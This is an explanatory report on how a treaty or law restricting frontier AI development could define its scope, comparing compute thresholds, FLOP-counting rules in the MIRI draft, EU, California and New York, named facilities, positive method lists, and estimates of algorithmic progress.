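# Defining restricted frontier AI training and testing: compute thresholds, named facilities and positive lists

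## What an agreement to restrict frontier AI has to define

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models in large data centres. Researchers, and recently many employees of these companies, have proposed that governments slow or stop the development of more capable models. A law or treaty that does this has to state which work it covers, because the same chips and much of the same software are also used for ordinary chatbots and scientific research.

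No binding international limit on AI training exists as of early December 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the most detailed proposal, a full treaty text with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt before anyone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

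### How a frontier model is made

A large language model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers start with random values for the parameters and run a computation that gradually adjusts them. Any computation that adjusts a model's parameters is a training run, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

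Pre-training comes first and has usually been the largest training run. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that fragment more likely. After trillions of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text, though it follows instructions poorly.

Post-training is any training that comes after pre-training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model in the same way on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from post-training, so a rule that counted only pre-training would miss the training behind that gain.

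Inference is running a trained model to get outputs, with its parameters fixed, as happens whenever a chatbot replies. In practice, inference is hard to separate cleanly from training, because training by reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. The model has to produce many attempts before its parameters change.

Two other activities accompany these stages. Before a large run, researchers test changes to the model's design, data or training method in many small experiments and keep what works. During and after the run, evaluators measure what the model can do.

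An agreement could restrict training, research or inference. Scher and colleagues would restrict large training runs and research into better methods. They argue that both make AI more capable, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They would leave inference on today's models largely unrestricted. But once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or that could do much of the work of AI research, an agreement would have to control inference too, and they expect such controls to be far more invasive.

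### Two meanings of testing

"Testing" can mean experiments to find out whether a new method works, or evaluations of a trained model, for instance to check whether it can find flaws in software or whether it deceives its users. Experiments are a main route to more capable models, while safety rules depend on evaluations. A treaty that banned "testing of frontier AI" without defining the term would outlaw the safety checks too. If the treaty exempted testing instead, developers would have an incentive to relabel their research as testing.

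Officials already use the word "testing" without defining it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to swap best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The context makes it clear that he meant evaluations, but a treaty clause would have to make its meaning clear on its own.

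### Why drafters do not simply ban dangerous capabilities

Proponents of limits worry about what a model can do, so it would be natural to prohibit any model that can, say, design a pathogen or replace human AI researchers. Article I of the MIRI draft begins with roughly this kind of ban, forbidding the parties to develop or deploy ASI by any means. It also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because it is uncertain when further progress would produce ASI. Most of the drafting difficulty lies in this second obligation.

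A developer planning a training run can forecast fairly well how accurately the model will predict text, but that forecast doesn't show which abilities the model will have. Evaluators discover those after training, and some come to light much later, when a user finds a better way to prompt the model. Scher and colleagues hold that there is no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. By the time an inspector could show that a model breaches a capability ban, the model already exists as a file that can be copied or stolen.

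Some proposals still include capability in the rule. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would have the US government measure the capability of frontier models, perhaps with a composite of benchmark scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and use the result to adjust limits on how companies divide their computation. A company might have to devote at least 70% to inference for outside users and 25% to safety work whose code and outputs it publishes, leaving 5% for everything else. The publication requirement is meant to spare auditors from having to distinguish safety research from capability research.

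The same proposal includes a cap on how capable a model may be if a company uses it to automate AI research. The enforceable version of the cap is a waiting period, because an auditor can check a date much more easily than a capability. The company may use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Lifland and colleagues would ideally regulate risk itself, with outside assessors certifying that a company stays under, for example, a 1% existential risk per month. They concede that such judgments are subjective and that the scheme would work less well under a malicious or incompetent government.

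How much a rule can rely on capability therefore depends on how much its drafters trust the people who measure it. Drafters with little trust instead base the rule on things an inspector can count, visit or look up.

### One training run under three kinds of rule

Suppose a company trains a model on 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 43 days. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second (FLOP/s), and a well-run job might get 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Over 43 days, or 3.7 million seconds, the 2,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) in total. That is a little below the figure that Scher and colleagues cite for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Suppose also that the company uses a form of reinforcement learning that its own researchers devised a few months earlier.

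Under a compute threshold, whether the run is legal depends only on the total compute it uses. It is illegal if the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, and legal if the ceiling is 10²⁵. The company can calculate the total before it starts, and an inspector with access to the chips and their records can check it. Instead of banning runs above the threshold, an agreement may only require the company to report them or seek approval.

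If the agreement instead confines large-scale work to named facilities, whether a training run is allowed depends on where the 2,000 chips are. The run may go ahead in a registered data centre with inspectors on site, under whatever conditions apply there, but the same run in an unregistered warehouse is a violation. A stricter version of the rule treats keeping the chips at an unregistered site as a violation, even before anyone has trained anything. Scher and colleagues favour the stricter version for all but small sets of chips, since inspectors cannot verify what chips are doing without knowing where they are.

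A list regulates training and testing by method. A positive list names what is permitted, and everything else is prohibited or needs approval. If a company invents a new form of reinforcement learning after officials write the list, it must apply and wait before trying the method, even at a small scale and even if the method is harmless. A negative list names what is prohibited and permits everything else, so the same method would be lawful, even if dangerous, until the regulator noticed it and added it to the list.

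Scher and colleagues combine compute thresholds, named facilities and positive lists. Their inspectors would check that medium-sized runs in monitored facilities use only approved methods, for example those on a whitelist, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence that restricted research had taken place. The three devices support one another because nobody can verify the total operations run on chips that nobody has located, and a fixed compute limit becomes less restrictive over time if researchers can keep finding more efficient methods.

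### Who wants such limits, and who rejects them

MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last decades. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system pursue human interests, and that even a 10% chance of extinction, which they report is many experts' estimate, would be unacceptable. They also think the halt must be global. If the United States paused alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Because the United States and China do not trust each other, each would need definitions that let it verify the other's compliance for itself. The researchers acknowledge that a halt would mean losing benefits from AI, giving up the US lead and exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They also write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

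Others want development to continue, but more slowly. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for this. Lifland and colleagues take "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. They would start with American law and extend it abroad later. This camp needs limits that officials can tighten or relax as they learn more, so a permanent ceiling is of little use to them.

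Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will refuse any pacing deal that permanently fixes China in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. If they are right, a definition must also be neutral between a country with many advanced chips and one with fewer. A limit on computation, for instance, affects the two differently.

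The US administration rejects international limits. President Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his preferred name for AI. He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at home, the vice president has praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

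The main argument on this side is that American laboratories must keep their lead over China. Bessent holds that this lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Yet in the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Washington is thus willing to restrict China's computing hardware but objects to limits that would bind its own developers.

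### The US-China dialogue and the White House accord

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026).

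The Shenzhen summit in November added one substantive point. By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This rule covers the use of AI and does not restrict training. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety but did not describe the guardrails. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese outlet UDN.

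The White House accord is a one-page domestic document that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed on 29 September. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), it provides for internal controls that track what models can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. None of this has legal force. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a commentator who negotiated binding agreements for the US committee that screens foreign investment points out that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. The word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly about standards.

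After meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House announced a timetable for the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month, and would have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. The standards cover matters such as whether a model gains access to computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the announced milestones limits how much computation a company may use for training, where it may train or which methods it may try.

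## How compute thresholds are set and counted

### Estimating the size of a training run

For most language models, a developer can estimate the computation a training run will take from two numbers that it chooses in advance. One is the number of parameters, N. The other is the number of training tokens, D. A token is the fragment of text, usually a word or part of one, that the model predicts at each step. The total computation C, in FLOP, is then approximately:

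C = 6 × N × D

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

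The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should count compute under the EU's AI Act, give this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N should be the number used per token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if N is 37 billion and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if N is 671 billion. Scher and colleagues cite 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this model, which matches the count using 37 billion.

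Companies can also calculate training compute from hardware use, as in the earlier example of 2,000 chips running for 43 days. In one of the European Commission's examples, a company used 370,000 hours of H100 time, which comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at half the chip's peak speed. The hardware method works for any kind of training, including reinforcement learning, where 6ND leaves out most of the compute.

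### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Permitted runs above 10²² FLOP need advance approval and are subject to monitoring, while smaller runs need no permission. Training the 70-billion-parameter model would be prohibited because it takes about six times the 10²⁴ limit.

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and describes both as only near the frontier. The largest published figures are much higher. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the biggest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation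 behind AI models, estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, about 500 times the MIRI ceiling. Most leading developers don't publish their totals, so figures for their models are outsiders' estimates.

MIRI does not claim that these models pose the dangers it worries about. It argues for a low ceiling on the grounds that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or a system that can do AI research by itself. Companies use "scaling laws" to forecast how well a model will predict text, but these laws assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, and both are improving quickly. MIRI also thinks that current models may be close to some dangerous capabilities, including autonomous AI research. Its researchers compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and say the sensible response is to brake.

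The threshold is also meant to leave some margin for technical progress during negotiations. The proposal assumes the agreement would take effect one to two years after it was proposed. By then, better methods would have made a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable than one trained with the same amount of compute today.

These arguments support a low ceiling, but not 10²⁴ specifically. The same uncertainty could justify 10²³, and someone who gave more weight to the benefits of AI could use it to defend 10²⁵. MIRI accepts that too low a limit would sacrifice a great deal of value, calls its figures best guesses and expects negotiators to revisit them.

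Enforcement gives some reason to set a higher threshold, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000 chips. MIRI gave this little weight, partly because the draft separately limits unmonitored hardware to 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed, or five years at a more realistic 40% of peak. But MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably detect clusters this small, and a larger hidden cluster would finish sooner.

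The 10²² threshold is meant to avoid restricting ordinary users. Sixteen H100s running at peak speed take about a week to reach it, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues also consider models trained at that scale to have been innocuous so far.

Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit on post-training to deal with models that predate the agreement. Developers have released the parameters of many such models, and no government can recall all the copies. The draft therefore allows people to keep using them but restricts large modifications. It treats any further training of an older model as post-training, so a developer couldn't escape the 10²³ limit by describing a big new run as a continuation of pre-training. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what already exists. That treaty made the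 naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, whereas the draft doesn't require anyone to delete a model.

The draft would also let the treaty's technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. The body's head could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

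### Rival proposals and their numbers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight works on verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four focus on verification and do not specify a threshold. The works that give a numerical threshold are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). The last column of the table shows how each proposal applies to the 70-billion-parameter model.

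| Proposal | Prohibits training above (FLOP) | Requires a licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | A run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² | Prohibited |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No figure given | Below the ceiling |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Below both thresholds |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Below both thresholds |

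The proposed ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre both set theirs at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would allow a licensed developer to carry out a run twice the size of the Grok 4 estimate. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit a new run as large as the one behind Llama 3.1, and MIRI would prohibit one a quarter the size of DeepSeek-R1's. The proposals therefore differ on whether to allow runs that use as much computation as today's best models. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre also limit the speed of computing clusters, so their high ceilings alone don't show how permissive their schemes are. For modifications of existing models, Miotti and colleagues set no numerical threshold and instead require a licence for changes that increase capability.

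*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals whose thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest comes from a 2023 treaty proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti co-wrote, begins to require a licence at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times higher.

### Oversight above a threshold instead of a ban

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a developer could train a model above the compute threshold if it accepted audits of its models, security and management. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models, would set the threshold and decide how to count compute towards it. They would evaluate the model at intervals during development and at the end. If they found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to ensure that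 development paused. Some earlier plans would let a joint international laboratory train models that nobody else may train, but this proposal includes no such exception.

This makes the exact threshold matter less. The institutes could start with a low one, because the result would be audits of some harmless models, whereas each reduction in MIRI's ceiling prohibits more useful work. If they set the threshold too high, a dangerous model escapes scrutiny, as it would under a ban with the same threshold.

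The treaty then depends on the audits being reliable. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is an immature science, and they cite a statement by the UK's AI safety institute that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model may do badly in a test because the evaluators asked the wrong questions. Evaluations during training would catch some problems earlier than a single test at the end, but they can find a capability only once the model has it.

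### The thresholds in existing laws

The European Union, California and New York have all put compute thresholds into law. Developers who cross a threshold take on duties, but none of the three laws bans a training run because of its size.

The EU applies two compute thresholds under its AI Act. According to the European Commission, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The 70-billion-parameter model, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls between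 the two thresholds.

A model above the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is presumed to match the most advanced models. A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. It may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but the Commission does not consider added safeguards enough to show this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the capabilities or impact equivalent, and it may adjust the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to recall a model from the market.

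The European Commission counts fine-tuning differently depending on who does it. If the original provider continues to train a model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new computation to the old. If another company modifies the model, it becomes a provider only when the modification uses more than one-third of the original training computation, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the corresponding figures as one-third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. A company could therefore use 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune someone else's 10²⁵-FLOP model without becoming its provider. That is ten times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training.

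California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change the compute threshold.

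New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the statute itself. It imposes similar duties on large developers, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The 70-billion-parameter model reaches about 6% of the threshold in both states.

### Which operations count

All these rules depend on a compute total, and two people counting in good faith could reach totals different enough to change the legal result. The fullest official guidance is the annex to the European Commission's guidelines. Under the annex, providers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, apart from listed exceptions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for a wider count, because developers who want to stay under a threshold will look for computation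 they can leave out.

**Numerical precision.** Computers can store each number in a model with 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If a treaty counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, a run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations at 8 bits would count as 0.9 × 10²⁴ and fall below MIRI's ceiling. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The European Commission counts every operation equally. The two rules give the same total for 8-bit training, but for 32-bit training Scher and colleagues' total would be about double the Commission's if one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones.

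**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Producing a token requires only the prediction step, about 2N operations. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best tenth, the writing takes 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission counts all of it, including the discarded nine-tenths, because the developer had to generate everything to select the best. This would raise the total for the earlier example from 6.3 to 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run leaves unclear whether compute used to generate data beforehand counts. If it does, generating the data in this example would by itself exceed the draft's ceiling.

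The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, since a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text. But a developer could exploit this by publishing its data before using it. Casper and colleagues also favour an exemption for free, open resources, but suggest that regulators might still count what the developer itself released in, for instance, the six months before the project began.

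**Failed runs and experiments.** Large training runs sometimes go wrong, and the developer returns to an earlier saved version. Suppose a company abandons a run after using 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then starts again and trains the finished model with 0.9 × 10²⁴. The whole project used 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission does not count computation that improves a model only through what the researchers learn from it, such as exploratory research and discarded experiments with synthetic data. Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches of development, because otherwise a company could keep a substantial part of a project out of the count.

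The better rule depends on the purpose. The narrower count makes sense for judging how capable one model is likely to be, because an abandoned attempt adds nothing to the model's parameters. A government that wants to limit how much frontier development a company does would have to count abandoned attempts too, since companies learn from them.

**Evaluations and safety training.** The European Commission doesn't count compute used for evaluations or for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, so testing a model more thoroughly doesn't move a company closer to the threshold. Casper and colleagues would extend the exemption to training that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. They recognise that companies may present ordinary capability work as safety work, and would require companies to justify each exemption in an itemised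 report that regulators can audit.

**Repeated post-training.** The EU and California add a developer's later training to the original total. The MIRI draft applies its limit of 10²³ FLOP to each post-training run, and its articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each be legal, although their total would be nine times the limit. Inspectors would see these runs, because each is above 10²² FLOP, and could refuse to approve them. Runs just below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so a developer could in principle reach nearly 10²⁴ FLOP with a hundred of them. That would take about two years on 16 H100s at peak speed. A cumulative limit for each model would close the gap, but every later developer would then need a reliable record of the compute earlier developers had used.

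In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less computation. In July 2025 the European Commission decided that providers need not count the computation used to train the teacher, but must count the computation the teacher uses to generate non-public training data. A student with 10²⁴ FLOP of counted computation is therefore below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, even if training its teacher took 10²⁶.

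Casper and colleagues consider this loophole serious enough to make accounting rules largely ineffective, and they had supported the Commission's earlier draft, which did count teachers. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers. But counting teachers in full also has a drawback, because one teacher can train hundreds of students, and adding all of its compute to each would put even very small models above the threshold. The loophole matters more for a treaty like MIRI's, because many of the models that people could keep using are well above the new ceiling and could serve as teachers.

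Developers can merge two models that share an architecture by averaging their parameters, and the result sometimes combines the strengths of both. The averaging takes almost no computation. The European Commission counts the training behind all the models that go into the merger, so merging two models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP produces one that counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which crosses the EU threshold without any new training. This count probably overstates the merged model's capability, particularly if both models descend from the same original and their shared pre-training is counted twice. Under the MIRI draft, a simple average might not count as a training run, because it involves no search or learning.

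Even with an agreed list of what to include, some figures will be estimates. A developer that buys outputs from another company's model may not know how much computation those outputs required. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend a second, independent threshold based on cost, since the purchase price is on record. A cost threshold would also cover developers who replace machine-written data with expensive human work, which adds nothing to the FLOP count.

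The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly above the threshold. An error of that size does little harm when crossing the threshold triggers reporting and safety duties. In a treaty between rivals, it could be the difference between a lawful training run and a violation, and each side would have reason to suspect the other of using the margin of error to exceed the limit.

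## Why a fixed compute threshold loses track of capability

Even an exact compute total becomes a poorer guide to a model's capability over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. This algorithmic progress comes from better model designs and training procedures, and most measurements of it also include improvements in training data. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given capability, a threshold fixed in FLOP permits models as capable as those that previously needed twice the limit.

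### How quickly the required computation falls

The most widely cited estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy falls about threefold each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, all measuring how well a model predicts standard collections of text. They fitted an equation in which error shrinks as parameters and data increase, and each passing year has the same effect as a fixed percentage increase in both. On their best fit, the computation needed halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold fall each year.

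That estimate covers pre-training only. It also assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, now calls clearly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he accepts a critic's point that the assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. Using updated data, he gives a wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

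Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of capability. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, then related each model's capability C to its training computation F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from scaling up a model without changing how the developer trains it, and b is the quality of the training method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The reported values are Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, so the computation needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, in a year.

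The weak point is k, because measuring it requires several models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. The researchers had enough data for only three generations of Meta's Llama, 12 models in all. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold fall each year and Llama 3.1 alone implies a twentyfold fall, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold fall.

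Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher and first-named author of its draft agreement, asked a slightly different question in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025): once somebody has built a model with a certain capability, how quickly does the training computation needed to match it fall? For each of several scores on a composite of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how fast the requirement fell. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls about 60-fold.

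The annual fall shown by these lines ranges from twofold to 30,000-fold. One reader objected that this spread shows the method is unreliable, but also forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year for models matching a particular DeepSeek model. As a check, Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training computation and did better on the benchmarks. However, the newer model writes far more text before it answers and costs more to run, so extra computation at inference offsets part of the saving in training.

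Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on the leading model's outputs and know that the result is possible. Scher's figures also include gains from post-training, and may overstate the capability of recent models because developers now train for the kinds of task in the index. Allowing for other evidence, Scher expects a 20-fold fall each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Ho's own guess for all training is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

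### How soon a limit stops working

Suppose the computation needed for a fixed capability falls r-fold every year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ / rᵗ FLOP after t years. It will take 10²² FLOP, the point below which the MIRI draft requires no approval, once rᵗ = 100. The time this takes is:

t = ln(100) / ln(r)

| Estimate | Annual fall in computation needed | Years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
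|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Ho's own guess, for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 |

On these central estimates, a model that the draft prohibits when it takes effect could thus become, one to four years later, one that anyone may train without permission. Small hidden clusters also become more useful. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed need five years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. After two years of threefold annual progress, they could train an equally capable model in about 200 days, and after two years of sixteenfold annual progress, in a week.

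Which rate matters depends on the danger the drafters want to prevent. If they want to stop more people from obtaining a capability that already exists, such as help with making a biological weapon, they should use the catch-up rate. MIRI mainly wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and for that purpose the catch-up rate probably overstates the problem. As Ho points out, learning from an existing model reduces the computation needed to match its capabilities but does not by itself produce higher ones. But the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier is harder to measure, because it depends on what old methods would have achieved with far more computation.

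The formula also assumes that r stays constant. All these estimates come from a period when research was unrestricted and the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. An agreement that limited compute might also slow algorithmic progress.

### Whether a limit on computation would slow research

Barnett (2025), who also works at MIRI, tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by listing 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimating the computation and hardware behind the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Nine needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and did not require training a full model.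 Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This research took more compute than the papers report, since they leave out failed experiments and many of the later trials that showed an idea working at scale. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly and look for ideas that need little of it to test. Barnett also found that, among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the experiments behind such an innovation in 2028 will typically take 10²⁴ FLOP and use about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow research. MIRI's ceiling is also 10²⁴ FLOP, but it applies to each training run, so researchers could stay within it by dividing the same experiments among smaller runs.

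*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to expect a slowdown. Ho and colleagues had found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace where the improvement came from. They removed modern components from a small model one by one and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the changes they tested cut the computation needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested still left the total below a factor of 100 at small scale.

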